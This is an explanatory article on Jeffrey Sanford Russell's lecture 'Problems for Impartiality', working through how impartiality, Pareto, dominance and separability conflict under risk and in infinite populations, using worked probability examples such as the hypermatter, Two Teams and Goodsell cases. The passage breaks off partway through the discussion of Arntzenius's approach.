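# Jeffrey Sanford Russell's "Problems for Impartiality": conflicts between impartiality, Pareto and dominance under risk

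## What Russell set out to test, and the principles involved

In moral philosophers' debates about the future, impartiality is the idea that everyone's welfare counts equally. A benefit to a person born ten thousand years from now adds as much good to the world as the same benefit to a neighbour today. Jeffrey Sanford Russell's *Problems for Impartiality* (2022) is a lecture about conflicts between this idea and principles about risk. Russell, a philosopher at the University of Southern California, gave it at All Souls College, Oxford, on 16 June 2022, in a series that commemorates the philosopher Derek Parfit. The organisers had announced it in the Global Priorities Institute's *Parfit Memorial Lecture 2022* (2022) as "Problems for Intergenerational Equity". That title is a little narrow, since the principle Russell discussed covers distance in space as well as in time.

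Russell set out to test a premise of longtermism, the view that anyone who wants to do as much good as possible should give priority to actions that affect the very distant future. The argument for longtermism is that people in the far future count as much as people now, and there could be vastly more of them, so together they count for vastly more. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two of the view's main defenders, concluded that near-term effects are often "little more than tiebreakers".

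Philosophers have mostly assumed that future people matter as much as present people. Frank Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to give a benefit less weight merely because it comes later; Parfit called it "outrageous" and John Broome "reprehensible". Parfit imagined a twenty-one-year-old who must die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted more dessert, and asked how anyone could justify that. Russell told his audience that he did not know whether impartiality is true, but that he thought the case against it was underrated and that a premise on which so much depends should be tested hard. He argued mostly through stories and diagrams. The proofs are in companion papers, above all Hong and Russell's *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation* (2024).

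### What "better overall" means

An *outcome* is one complete way things might turn out, including who lives and how well each person fares. A *prospect* assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, and each state has a probability. If a coin toss decides whether Ann or Bob receives a dose of medicine, the toss is a prospect with two states. All the principles in the lecture are about which of two outcomes or two prospects is better overall.

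Impartiality is about what is better overall, not what a particular person ought to do. In Russell's example, he has one dose of a life-saving medicine and could give it to his own child or to yours. Perhaps he ought to give it to his own, because of their special relationship. It does not follow that the world goes better if his child gets the medicine. Impartiality implies only that it would be no worse overall for his child to miss out than for yours, and a parent can accept this while still favouring their own child.

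The distinction between the two questions is old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) begins its discussion with Henry Sidgwick, who thought it self-evident that one person's good matters no more than another's from "the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe". He also thought that a rational being must aim at the good of all. Thomas Nagel agreed that everyone's good matters equally but questioned whether we must aim at the good of all, since each of us also has our own life to live. Russell's Impartiality principle adopts Sidgwick's claim about equal importance and leaves Nagel's question open.

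### From one person to large numbers

Russell states *Impartiality* for two people. If they are equally well off, it is just as good overall for one to be better off by a certain amount as for the other, wherever and whenever they live. He infers from this that a harm to each of *n* people is exactly as bad as the same harm to *n* other people who are equally well off, even if those others live much later.

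Impartiality between two people extends to larger groups when it is applied repeatedly. Suppose that either Ann and Bob will each suffer a year of pain, or Chen and Dora will, a thousand years from now, and that all four are otherwise equally well off. Moving the pain from Ann to Chen makes things neither better nor worse, and the same is true of moving it from Bob to Dora. So the two outcomes are equally bad. The same argument works for a million people, with a million steps instead of two.

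Impartiality also implies a principle that economists call *finite anonymity*, which says that swapping two people's welfare leaves an outcome exactly as good. Suppose Ann's welfare is 3 and Bob's is 7. If both had started at 3, giving Bob four extra units would produce this outcome, and giving Ann four extra units would produce the swapped one. Impartiality implies that these two outcomes are equally good. Repeated swaps can produce any rearrangement of finitely many people, but no finite number of swaps can produce a rearrangement that moves infinitely many.

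### Principles about risk

Suppose Ann and Bob have the same disease and there is one dose of a cure. One plan is to flip a fair coin to decide who gets it. The other is to roll a die, giving the dose to Ann on a 1 or 2 and to Bob on a 3 or 4, and wasting it on a 5 or 6. Each of them has a 1/2 chance of getting the dose with the coin, but only a 1/3 chance with the die. *Ex ante Pareto* is the principle that a prospect which is better for every individual is better overall, so it implies that the coin is better overall. (The weak form replaces "better" with "at least as good".) Russell calls the principle "Better for Everyone", and that name captures most of its appeal, because if everybody's chances improve, it is hard to see on whose behalf anyone could complain. Hong and Russell add that the principle is about what is good for people under a single set of probabilities, not what they prefer,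 so the well-known puzzles about groups whose members hold conflicting beliefs do not apply to it.

*Statewise dominance* compares prospects state by state rather than person by person. Suppose Ann and Bob can plant wheat or barley, and a coin flip represents the weather. If they plant wheat, both end up at welfare level 5 on heads and 3 on tails. If they plant barley, both end up at 4 on heads and 2 on tails. Wheat is the better prospect because its outcome is better whichever way the coin lands. The weak form of the principle, which Russell calls "Surely as Good", is that one prospect is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good in every state. Hong and Russell defend the principle on the grounds that we rank prospects because we want better outcomes and often cannot tell which option will bring them. When we can tell, they argue, the comparison should be easy.

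Statewise dominance doesn't settle many easy cases. Suppose one prospect puts Ann and Bob at level 10 on heads and 0 on tails, and another puts them at 0 on heads and 11 on tails. Neither is better in both states. But which side of the coin gives the good outcome hardly matters, and an even chance of 11 seems better than an even chance of 10. *Stochastic dominance* captures this idea. It says that one prospect is at least as good as another if, for every outcome, it is at least as likely to yield something at least that good. Russell's *Fixing Stochastic Dominance* gives counterexamples to the usual wording for cases where outcomes are infinitely valuable or cannot be compared with one another. But the lecture applies the principle to outcomes that are each a finite number of people suffering, and these can all be ranked from better to worse.

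According to the last of these principles, *separability*, how two prospects compare does not depend on people whose own prospects are the same under both. For example, Ann might have a choice between a treatment that works half the time and one that works a third of the time, while Bob, far away, has a one-in-four chance of recovery either way. Under separability, Ann's treatments would compare the same way if Bob were certain to recover, or certain not to. Nearly all practical reasoning about doing good relies on something like this principle. Without it, as Russell points out, we might need to know how everyone else in the universe is doing before we could compare two options. An egalitarian might still object that how much Ann's recovery matters depends on how Bob is doing.

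These principles matter especially to utilitarians. Utilitarianism, roughly, ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, and its best-known formal defence comes from the economist John Harsanyi. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) summarises his 1955 theorem: if every individual and the social planner have preferences that follow expected utility (the value of each outcome weighted by its probability), then the Pareto principle yields a utilitarian ranking.

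A two-person case shows how the principles combine. Ann at 10 and Bob at 0 is as good as Ann at 0 and Bob at 10, by finite anonymity. Suppose a fair coin decides between these outcomes. Either result is as good as Ann at 10 and Bob at 0, so the toss is as good as that outcome for certain, by statewise dominance. If welfare is on an expected-utility scale, an even chance of 10 or 0 is worth a certain 5 to each person, so the toss is also as good as both at 5, by ex ante Pareto. It follows that Ann at 10 and Bob at 0 is exactly as good as both at 5, so only total welfare matters in this comparison.

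Egalitarians will want to reject at least one step. Those who care about fair chances can deny that the toss is no better than giving everything to Ann, and those who care about equal results can deny that it is as good as 5 each. A utilitarian accepts every step, which is why Russell thinks a conflict between impartiality, Pareto and dominance is especially awkward for utilitarians who like Harsanyi's argument. Others have since taken the same tradition further against impartiality. According to *Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality* (2026), a rational person who wants only what is best for each of infinitely many individuals must care about some of them more than others.

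### Rearranging an infinite population

Finite anonymity is a modest form of impartiality. Under a stronger principle, which economists call strong anonymity, *every* rearrangement of welfare leaves an outcome equally good, even one that affects infinitely many people. The two principles differ only in infinite populations, where strong anonymity faces problems even without risk.

The standard illustration comes from Hamkins and Montero's *With infinite utility, more needn't be better*. A population has one person at each integer level of welfare, including the negative levels, and everyone's welfare then rises by one.

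| Person | … | a | b | c | d | e | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | … | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
| After | … | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | … |

Every person is better off, so by Pareto the second outcome is better. But there is still exactly one person at each level, so the second outcome is a rearrangement of the first, and by strong anonymity the two are equally good. This conflict cannot arise with finitely many people, because raising everyone would raise the total, and rearranging people cannot.

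Hamkins and Montero sided with the rearrangement, arguing that the pattern of welfare is what matters and that it has not changed. Lauwers and Vallentyne (2004), in *Infinite Utilitarianism*, defended Pareto. If infinitely many people are at zero and one of them is raised to 1, the sum goes from 0 to 1, which is an improvement. Raising everybody else to 1 surely makes things no worse, so everyone at 1 is better than everyone at 0. They then assume that a comparison depends only on how much each person gains or loses, not on the level where that person started. Raising everyone by one from the whole-number levels involves the same gains, so it too is an improvement. The argument is strong for people who already add up welfare. Lauwers and Vallentyne did not offer it to egalitarians, who have reason to reject the final assumption.

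The more a Pareto principle demands, the more easily it conflicts with impartiality. If an outcome is better whenever someone gains and no one loses, two welfare levels are enough for a conflict. For example, if people are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the even-numbered at level 1 and the odd-numbered at level 0, then raising person 1 to level 1 still leaves infinitely many people at each level, so the result is a rearrangement of the original. If the principle applies only when *everyone* gains, a conflict requires a richer range of levels. When there is a lowest possible level, outcomes can be ranked by how few people are at that level, then by how few are at the next level up, and so on. This ranking respects both principles, because raising everyone empties the lowest occupied level and counting people ignores their identities. Dubey and Laguzzi (2026), in *A Social Welfare Function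 Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, build a numerical measure on this idea. They show that such a measure exists exactly when the possible levels contain no series that, like the positive and negative whole numbers, continues step by step forever both upwards and downwards. Hamkins and Montero's example uses such a series.

*Permutation invariance* lies between these positions. Under this principle, rearranging who gets what in the same way in *two* outcomes does not change their relative ranking. It is compatible with Pareto, since everyone still gains by one when both rows of the table are reshuffled in the same way. As Goodman and Lederman (2024) explain in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, it also rules out rankings of infinite outcomes that depend on the order of generations, which finite anonymity permits.

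The drawback of combining impartiality with Pareto is that some outcomes become incomparable, a result Russell credits to Askell (2018), *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*. Suppose there are two separate infinite groups, the Reds and the Blues. In one outcome only the Reds are happy, and in another only the Blues are. Neither outcome can be better, since exchanging the groups would reverse the ranking. If they were equally good, then making some of the Reds unhappy, while leaving infinitely many happy, would by Pareto produce an outcome worse than the first, and therefore worse than the one with happy Blues. But exchanging the Blues with the remaining happy Reds would reverse this ranking too, so the new outcome would also have to be better than the one with happy Blues. The original two outcomes must therefore be incomparable.

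Early in the lecture, Russell called such puzzles well-known technical problems and set them aside. His own arguments need nothing stronger than Impartiality for pairs and the counting of finite numbers that follows from it. The conflicts come from risk, so giving up strong anonymity because of the table above does not avoid them.

### Why infinite futures matter

Russell had mixed feelings about infinite ethics. He said it might be a pointless distraction or the most important thing in the world, and that not knowing which was reason enough to study it. The future might really be infinite. In some religions the afterlife is endless, and in some speculative physics people could tunnel into new "pocket universes", whose inhabitants could create more in turn. The problems arise even if an infinite future is unlikely, as long as it has some positive probability. Unrealistic cases can also test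 a moral principle, just as philosophers learn from the rare case of a child drowning in a shallow pond.

Cosmology offers some support for the idea of an infinite population. Askell notes that satellite measurements strongly suggest the observable universe is flat, which fits an infinite universe, though a flat universe with an unusual overall shape could still be finite. If the theory of eternal inflation is true, new regions of space keep forming without end, which would also mean infinitely many inhabitants. Bostrom (2011) argued in *Infinite Ethics* that in such a world, theories that add up value seem to imply that it never matters what anyone does.

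Those are reasons to think that infinitely many people exist somewhere, but a sceptic could answer that nobody here can affect more than a few of them. The remaining reason in Russell's lecture is harder to dismiss. Some of his problems arise even if the future is certain to be finite, so long as nobody knows how long it will be. Suppose a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the number of generations that suffer doubles with every tail. Heads will eventually come up, so the number will be finite, but it has no upper limit. The hypermatter story that Russell begins with has the same structure.

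## Three conflicts, worked through with numbers

### Hypermatter on two planets

In Russell's story, a disaster has left behind "hypermatter" that threatens two planets, Alderaan and Bespin. It will eventually decay and cause widespread suffering, but nobody knows when, and the longer it takes, the more generations will suffer. The inhabitants can leave it alone or bury it in a special structure. Burying it will completely spare one planet, chosen at random, but on the other planet the suffering will start later and last longer.

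We can divide each planet's future into cohorts. Cohort 1 is the first generation, cohort 2 is the next two, cohort 3 is the next four, and so on, so cohort *n* has 2ⁿ⁻¹ generations. Suppose that all generations are the same size and that everyone is otherwise equally well off. The hypermatter decays at stage *n* with probability (1/3)(2/3)ⁿ⁻¹. These probabilities add up to 1, so it is certain to decay at some stage. If it decays at stage *n* and the inhabitants have left it alone, cohort *n* suffers on both planets. If they have buried it, cohort *n* + 1 suffers on one planet, chosen by a fair coin.

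| Stage of decay | Probability | Leave: generations that suffer | Bury: generations that suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1 on each planet, 2 in all | 2 on one planet |
| 2 | 2/9 | 2 on each planet, 4 in all | 4 on one planet |
| 3 | 4/27 | 4 on each planet, 8 in all | 8 on one planet |
| *n* | (1/3)(2/3)ⁿ⁻¹ | 2ⁿ⁻¹ on each planet, 2ⁿ in all | 2ⁿ on one planet |

Two advisers disagree about what to do. Dominic compares the options state by state. The same number of people suffer under both options, whenever the hypermatter decays and however the coin lands. Impartiality implies that it doesn't matter which planet they live on or when they live, so the two outcomes are equally bad in every state. Statewise dominance then implies that burying is exactly as good as leaving.

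Parvati compares the options person by person. This table gives each person's risk of suffering, which is the same on both planets.

| Cohort | Risk if they leave it | Risk if they bury it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2/9 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 4/27 | 1/9 |
| 4 | 8/81 | 2/27 |

Burying removes the first cohort's risk and cuts everyone else's by a quarter, because each later cohort's risk falls from two thirds of the previous cohort's original risk to half of it. Everyone who will ever live gets a better prospect, so by ex ante Pareto, burying is better. But Dominic argued that it is no better. Impartiality, ex ante Pareto and statewise dominance therefore cannot all be true.

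This could not happen if the expected number of sufferers were finite. That number is the sum of everyone's individual risks, so if every risk fell, the sum would have to fall too. But if the same number of people suffer in every state, the expected number must stay the same. In the hypermatter case, the expected number of suffering generations is infinite, and an infinite sum can stay infinite even when every term in it shrinks. Stage 1 contributes 1/3 × 2, or 2/3 of a generation, stage 2 contributes 8/9, stage 3 contributes 32/27, and each later stage contributes a third more than the one before.

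Suppose there is a cut-off, and the hypermatter must decay by stage 3. Stage 3 then takes all the remaining probability, 4/9. Burying still lowers the risk for cohorts 1, 2 and 3, but cohort 4, which would have been perfectly safe, now faces a risk of 2/9. Cohort 4 has eight generations on each planet, so its expected suffering rises by 16 × 2/9, or 32/9 generations. The earlier cohorts' combined expected suffering falls by the same amount. However late the cut-off comes, there is a last cohort whose risk rises while everyone else's falls. Without a cut-off there is no last cohort, so burying raises no cohort's risk.

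Dominic can use this to argue that burying only passes the harm along, and that it would be odd if passing it along forever made it smaller. Parvati can use it to ask him to name one person whom burying makes worse off. Hong and Russell have since proved a more general version of the conflict under much weaker assumptions about welfare and risk.

### One planet at a time

Russell's next case raises a problem without relying on ex ante Pareto, so someone who sides with Dominic can't avoid every problem by giving up that principle. There are now two caches of hypermatter, one on Alderaan and one on Bespin. Each planet decides only what to do with its own cache, and nothing either planet does can affect the other.

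A third adviser, Stockley, considers only Alderaan. If Alderaan leaves its cache, one generation suffers with probability 1/3, two with probability 2/9, four with probability 4/27, and so on. If it buries the cache, nobody suffers with probability 1/2, two generations suffer with probability 1/6, four with probability 1/9, and so on. To check for stochastic dominance, we compare each option's chance of turning out at least as badly as any given outcome.

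| Generations that suffer on Alderaan | At least 1 | At least 2 | At least 4 | At least 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 1 | 2/3 | 4/9 | 8/27 |
| Bury | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/9 |

Burying lowers each of these chances, so by stochastic dominance it is better for Alderaan to bury its cache. The same reasoning applies to Bespin.

Separability then extends these judgments about each planet to both planets together. If neither planet has buried its cache and Alderaan buries its own, nothing changes for anyone on Bespin, so the combined prospect is better. It gets better again if Bespin then buries its cache too, since nothing changes for anyone on Alderaan. Both planets burying their caches is therefore better than neither doing so.

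Unlike everything so far, the contradiction depends on how the two planets' fates are related. Russell reuses the diagram from the first case, so both caches decay at the same stage and a single coin determines what happens on both planets. Burying spares only Alderaan on heads and only Bespin on tails. The next table shows how many generations suffer across the two planets if the decay comes at stage 1. Every number doubles with each later stage.

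| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Neither planet buries | 2 | 2 |
| Only Alderaan buries | 1 | 3 |
| Both planets bury | 2 | 2 |

The top and bottom rows are the same at every stage, so by Impartiality and statewise dominance, both burying is exactly as good as neither burying, even though two successive improvements lead from one to the other.

The middle row shows how much the argument depends on separability. At any given stage, burying on Alderaan replaces a certain number of suffering generations with an even chance of none or twice as many. If only Alderaan buries its cache, the chance that at least three generations suffer across both planets rises from 2/3 to 13/18, so stochastic dominance gives no reason to prefer this combined prospect to the one where neither planet buries. The only reason to prefer it is that burying looks better when Bespin is ignored.

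Russell (2023), in *On two arguments for fanaticism*, proved a matching result about happy lives instead of suffering. Lottery W yields 2 happy lives with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities, but each prize is one life smaller (1, 3, 7 and so on), so W stochastically dominates both. An extra coin flip can link the lotteries. On heads, X yields 1 life and Y yields twice W's prize minus 1. On tails, Y yields 1 life and X yields twice W's prize minus 1. X and Y each keep their original probabilities, but together they always yield twice W's prize. By separability, two copies of W, one nearby and one in a distant galaxy, are better than X nearby and Y far away. Yet in every state, the two options yield the same number of happy lives. Russell credits the underlying mathematics to Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane.

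Those three concluded from it instead that two prospects can differ in value even if they give every outcome the same probability. Russell finds this hard to believe in this case, because the outcomes depend only on coin flips, so it would have to matter morally *which* coins someone used.

The result requires a form of separability strong enough to hold even when what happens far away is uncertain, has infinitely many possible outcomes, and is correlated with what happens nearby. Two weaker versions are consistent with stochastic dominance. Simple Separability covers only prospects with finitely many possible outcomes, and Background Independence applies only when there is no uncertainty about the distant part of the world. But Russell cannot find a good reason to accept Simple Separability that is not also a reason to accept the full principle. If distant events are irrelevant because they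 are the same under both options, it should not matter how many ways they could turn out.

The result requires only that making things worse in one galaxy can always be offset by making things sufficiently better in the other. This condition is weaker than full impartiality, which guarantees it in the hypermatter case.

Russell points out that this case differs from a prisoner's dilemma, though it may look like one. In a prisoner's dilemma, two people each do what is best for themselves, but each choice harms the other person, so both end up worse off. Here neither planet affects the other, so hidden harms can't explain why two local improvements produce no overall improvement.

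Losing separability would also undermine a common approach to infinite ethics, which is to consider only the finite part of the universe that people can affect and work out what is best there.

### A tiny chance of an endless utopia

Russell's third problem is a choice between two options. In the first, humanity is certain to build a utopia that lasts a trillion trillion years, after which nobody exists. In the second, humanity will almost certainly sink into mediocrity and despair for a trillion trillion years, but there is a one-in-a-trillion-trillion chance of a utopia that lasts forever.

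*Pascal's Principle* says that any increase in the probability of an infinite good, however small, is better than any finite gain. Anyone who accepts it must choose the long shot, even if the sure utopia lasted a trillion times longer and the chance of the endless one were a trillion times smaller. Russell takes the idea from Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century wager, in which a chance of eternal life is worth any finite stake.

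This goes beyond ordinary expected value with finite stakes. If the unlikely utopia lasted 10⁴⁸ years instead of forever, a 10⁻²⁴ chance of it would be worth 10²⁴ expected years, the same as the sure one, and lengthening the sure utopia would make it the better option. When the unlikely utopia is endless, no finite extension of the sure one is enough.

Russell claims that Impartiality makes Pascal's Principle very hard to avoid. He said the argument's additional premises were very modest, but that it was too technical for the talk, so he left the details to a note on his handout.

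A theorem about finite goods in Russell's paper on fanaticism also leads to the same wager. *Fanaticism* here is the view that for any finite good and any probability above zero, there is some larger finite good such that getting it with that probability is better than getting the smaller good for sure. Building on an argument by Beckstead and Thomas, Russell showed that fanaticism follows from stochastic dominance, Simple Separability, and the assumption that gains in one place can offset losses in another.

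A small example shows how the proof works. One option guarantees one happy life, and the other is a gamble with a 1/4 chance of five happy lives. The example assumes that only the number of happy lives matters. Both options also include the same uncertain events in a distant galaxy. If the gamble pays off, that galaxy has no happy lives. If it fails, the galaxy has one, two, three or four, each with an overall probability of 3/16.

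| Probability | 1/4 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 3/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant lives | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Total with the sure life | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Total with the gamble | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Both options can produce any total from 1 to 5. The gamble's odds differ from the sure life's only in that some probability moves from the worst total to the best. The gamble therefore stochastically dominates the sure life when the distant lives are included, and by Simple Separability it must also be better without them. The same construction works for a one in a thousand chance, with a thousand possible distant populations and a prize of 1,001 lives, and smaller chances only require larger prizes.

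This leads quickly to Pascal's wager, without assuming that the value of a gamble is its expected value. However small the chance of winning, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better than the sure utopia. If an endless utopia is better than any finite prize, then the same chance of an endless utopia is better still.

This argument also limits what people can gain by weakening separability. Simple Separability is one of the weaker principles that avoid the contradiction between Alderaan and Bespin, but together with the other two assumptions it still requires people to give up a guaranteed utopia for a tiny chance of something bigger.

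### When every population is finite

In the hypermatter case, only finitely many people ever suffer, but infinitely many generations live. Similar trouble arises even without an infinite population. In *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation*, Goodsell (2020) gives a paradox in which every possible outcome has a finite population, and which requires only that there be infinitely many *possible* people.

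Russell's target is a principle called *Anteriority*. It holds that two prospects are equally good overall if each possible person has the same chance of existing under both and, if they do exist, the same chances of reaching each level of welfare. The principle resembles ex ante Pareto. But when a choice affects who is born, it is unclear whether existing can be better or worse for someone than never existing. Anteriority leaves that question open, because it applies only when each person's chances are the same under both prospects.

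Goodsell's example involves possible people on Jupiter and Saturn. God tosses a fair coin until it lands tails and notes the number of tosses, *n*. God then presses a red or a blue button at random. Saturn's representative has already set the blue button to create 2ⁿ Saturnians. You now choose which button will create 2ⁿ Jovians. All these people would have the same level of welfare, and neither planet affects the other.

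If you choose red, either Jovians or Saturnians will exist, but not both. If you choose blue, there is an even chance that both groups will exist or that nobody new will. No possible person's chances depend on your choice. For example, the first two Jovians have a 1/2 chance of existing either way, and the next two have a 1/4 chance. By Anteriority, the two choices are equally good.

Goodsell places these choices in the middle of a chain of six prospects, (A) to (F). Choosing red is (C) and choosing blue is (D). In the table, J stands for Jovians and S for Saturnians, and the probability of each result is in brackets.

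| Prospect | People created | Why it is as good as the one above |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 J (1/2), 4 J (1/4), 8 J (1/8), … | |
| B | 2 J (1/4), 2 J (1/4), 4 J (1/8), 4 J (1/8), … | The chances are the same, listed in halves |
| C | 2 J (1/4), 2 S (1/4), 4 J (1/8), 4 S (1/8), … | Saturnians replace equally well-off Jovians |
| D | nobody (1/4), 2 J and 2 S (1/4), nobody (1/8), 4 J and 4 S (1/8), … | Everyone's chances are the same (Anteriority) |
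| E | nobody (1/4), 4 J (1/4), nobody (1/8), 8 J (1/8), … | Jovians replace equally well-off Saturnians |
| F | nobody (1/2), 4 J (1/4), 8 J (1/8), … | The chances of "nobody" add up to 1/2 |

If each prospect is as good as the one above it, then A is as good as F. But they differ only in that A creates two people with probability 1/2 where F creates nobody. If creating two people at this welfare level makes things better, A stochastically dominates F. If their lives are so terrible that creating them makes things worse, F dominates A. Either way, they are not equally good.

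Goodsell concludes that Anteriority is false, because the step from C to D is by far the weakest. The steps from B to C and from D to E rely on a modest form of impartiality, on which replacing one person with another at the same welfare level makes no difference. The other steps rest on stochastic dominance, which he considers more fundamental than Anteriority. Egalitarians who care about how welfare is finally distributed already reject Anteriority, but they might keep it for cases without inequality. The paradox still arises in those cases, since everyone in every outcome can have the same welfare.

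His conclusion has the unwelcome consequence that your choice of button matters even though it doesn't change anyone's chances, and that what the Saturnians did matters too. Parfit objected to averagism, the view that the best outcome has the highest average welfare, because it makes the welfare of the ancient Egyptians relevant to whether people should have children now. Goodsell argues that this objection is no longer decisive, because facts about people we cannot affect can change which prospect is better whether or not averagism is true.

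Restricting Anteriority to prospects with finitely many possible people makes it consistent with Russell's other principles. But if people's welfare has no upper limit and outcomes are ranked by total welfare, the conflict returns with just two people. Under one prospect, Ann and Bob are both at level 2 with probability 1/2, both at 4 with probability 1/4, both at 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Under the other, one of them is always at 2, and a fair coin toss determines who gets the higher level, which is 4 with probability 1/2, 8 with probability 1/4, and so on.

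| | Probability 1/2 | Probability 1/4 | Probability 1/8 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total if both get the same level | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
| Total if one of them is always at 2 | 6 | 10 | 18 | … |

Under both prospects, each person has a 1/2 chance of level 2, a 1/4 chance of level 4, and so on, so the restricted principle implies that the two are equally good. But stochastic dominance implies that the unequal prospect is better, since its total is always two units higher. An upper limit on how good a life can be would block this version of the paradox, but it would not help with the hypermatter case, where everyone is at one of just two welfare levels and only the number of sufferers grows.

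## Keeping impartiality, and what must go instead

Utilitarians accept all the principles that conflict in the hypermatter case. Because the case depends on exact counting, non-utilitarians who doubt that welfare adds up so neatly, or who dislike risk, could try to reject one of the steps. Hong and Russell showed that most of them face the same conflict.

### Two Teams

A hotel has infinitely many guests, each on either the Red Team or the Blue Team. Each team is divided into cohorts. Cohort *n* has 2^(*n*²) people, so the first has 2, the second 16, the third 512 and the fourth 65,536. The host tosses one coin to choose a team and then tosses another until it lands heads.

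There are two possible games. In One Team Wins, if the first heads comes on toss *n*, everyone in cohort *n* of the chosen team gets a cake. In Both Teams Can Win, the choice of team makes no difference. Nobody gets a cake if the first toss is heads, but if the first heads comes on toss *n* + 1, everyone in cohort *n* of both teams gets one.

| First heads on toss | Probability | Cakes in One Team Wins | Cakes in Both Teams Can Win |
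|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 512 | 32 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 65,536 | 1,024 |

In One Team Wins, a guest in the Red Team's second cohort gets a cake if the host chooses Red (probability 1/2) and the first heads comes on toss 2 (probability 1/4), so her chance is 1/8. In Both Teams Can Win, she gets one if the first heads comes on toss 3, which also has probability 1/8. Every guest has the same chance in both games, so by weak ex ante Pareto the games are equally good. But One Team Wins yields more cakes in every state, so by strict statewise dominance it is better.

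The conflict no longer depends on an exact tie between the totals. One Team Wins gives out four times as many cakes as the other game if the first heads comes on toss 2, sixteen times as many if it comes on toss 3, and so on. These growing margins let Hong and Russell drop the assumption that a cake is equally good for everyone.

### The general theorem

The general result compares benefits of any kind with a baseline for each person, which we can think of as a fairly good life. It assumes two principles about trade-offs. The first, *interpersonal compensation*, is that for any loss to finitely many people, some gain to finitely many others can outweigh it. The second, *stochastic compensation*, is that if a person would get a benefit in one event, and another event is at least as likely, then there is some benefit that would be at least as good for her if she got it in the second event instead.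 Theorem 1 states that these two principles are inconsistent with weak ex ante Pareto and strict statewise dominance.

The proof builds two prospects, Early and Late, in stages. Late gives nobody anything if the first toss is heads. By interpersonal compensation, some benefit to a finite group of Reds would be better than that outcome, and so would some benefit to a finite group of Blues. If the first toss is heads, Early benefits whichever of these groups belongs to the chosen team. Early therefore gives each member of both groups a 1/4 chance of a benefit.

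Late must now make up for this. There is also a 1/4 chance that the first heads comes on toss 2, so by stochastic compensation, some benefits on that toss would make up for what these people missed. Late gives both groups those benefits. But by interpersonal compensation, Early can have an even better outcome on toss 2 by benefiting new groups, which may be much larger. Late makes it up to the new groups on toss 3, and so on. This must continue forever, because otherwise the last groups would get nothing for what they missed. As a result, Late is at least as good as Early for every person, although Early has the better outcome in every state.

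Many critics of utilitarianism accept interpersonal compensation. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to the worse off, can accept it because helping many badly off people a lot is better than helping a few a little. Sufficientarians, who think that getting everyone above some threshold comes first, can too, because the baseline can be above the threshold.

Interpersonal compensation is also much weaker than adding up welfare. In an example from T. M. Scanlon, an electrician suffers a horrible shock so that a vast audience can keep watching a broadcast. If we add up welfare, enough viewers would justify his agony. Interpersonal compensation does not imply this, because everyone's baseline can be a life without agony, and because it allows that only very large benefits to others could make up for a large loss. But anyone who accepts finite anonymity must accept interpersonal compensation,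 since giving the same benefits to an equal number of other people would make up for any loss, and giving them to more people would be better still.

Stochastic compensation follows from the idea that a larger chance of something good is at least as good as a smaller chance of it. Lara Buchak's theory of risk aversion satisfies it. So do many theories that treat very small probabilities as zero, as long as they never rank a larger chance of a benefit below a smaller one.

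Treating small probabilities as zero also creates a problem. Suppose one in a million is small enough to ignore, and a million people each hold one ticket in a lottery for a cake. Each ticket is then worth nothing to its holder, so by weak ex ante Pareto the lottery is no better than giving nobody a cake. But someone is certain to win, so by statewise dominance the lottery is better.

People who want to keep equal weight must therefore give up statewise dominance, stochastic compensation or ex ante Pareto.

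### Giving up dominance

Frank Arntzenius proposed a theory in 2014 that violates statewise dominance. The theory first calculates each person's expected welfare, then adds up the differences between the options (Wilkinson 2020, *Infinite aggregation and risk*). Suppose an infinite line of people have welfare levels 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and a gamble would put them all at 2 or all at 0, with equal chances. Both options have an infinite expected total, so comparing totals doesn't help. But the gamble gives each person an expected level of 1, which is no worse for anyone and better for every second person. On this theory the gamble is therefore better, which seems right.

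Bostrom described a related method, without explicitly endorsing it. It uses the hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include infinitely large ones. If everyone in an endless line is at level 1, we can call the total ω. Raising one person by two units makes it ω + 2. We can then compare a guaranteed ω + 2 with a gamble between ω and ω + 3, and the gamble is better if the chance of ω is below 1/3. The method also gives arbitrary results. If people's levels are 1, −2, 1, 1, −2, 1 and so on, the running total cycles through 1, −1 and 0. Whether this is better or worse than everyone being at 0 depends on a technical choice in setting up the numbers.

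Wilkinson's main objection is a case where the approach favours an option that is certain to turn out worse. A new energy source will start working at an unknown time and then cause pollution that never fully disappears. Successive cohorts contain 1, 2, 4, 8 people and so on, and the source has a 1/2ⁿ chance of starting with cohort *n*. That cohort's members gain two units each. Every later cohort loses one unit in total, shared equally among its members. Whenever the source starts, the total gain is finite and the total loss is infinite.

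Yet everyone's expected welfare rises. A member of cohort 2 has a 1/4 chance of gaining two units and a 1/2 chance of losing half a unit, so she expects to gain 1/4 of a unit. A member of cohort 3 expects to gain 1/16. Later cohorts expect smaller gains, but nobody expects a loss, so Arntzenius's approach favours using the energy source.

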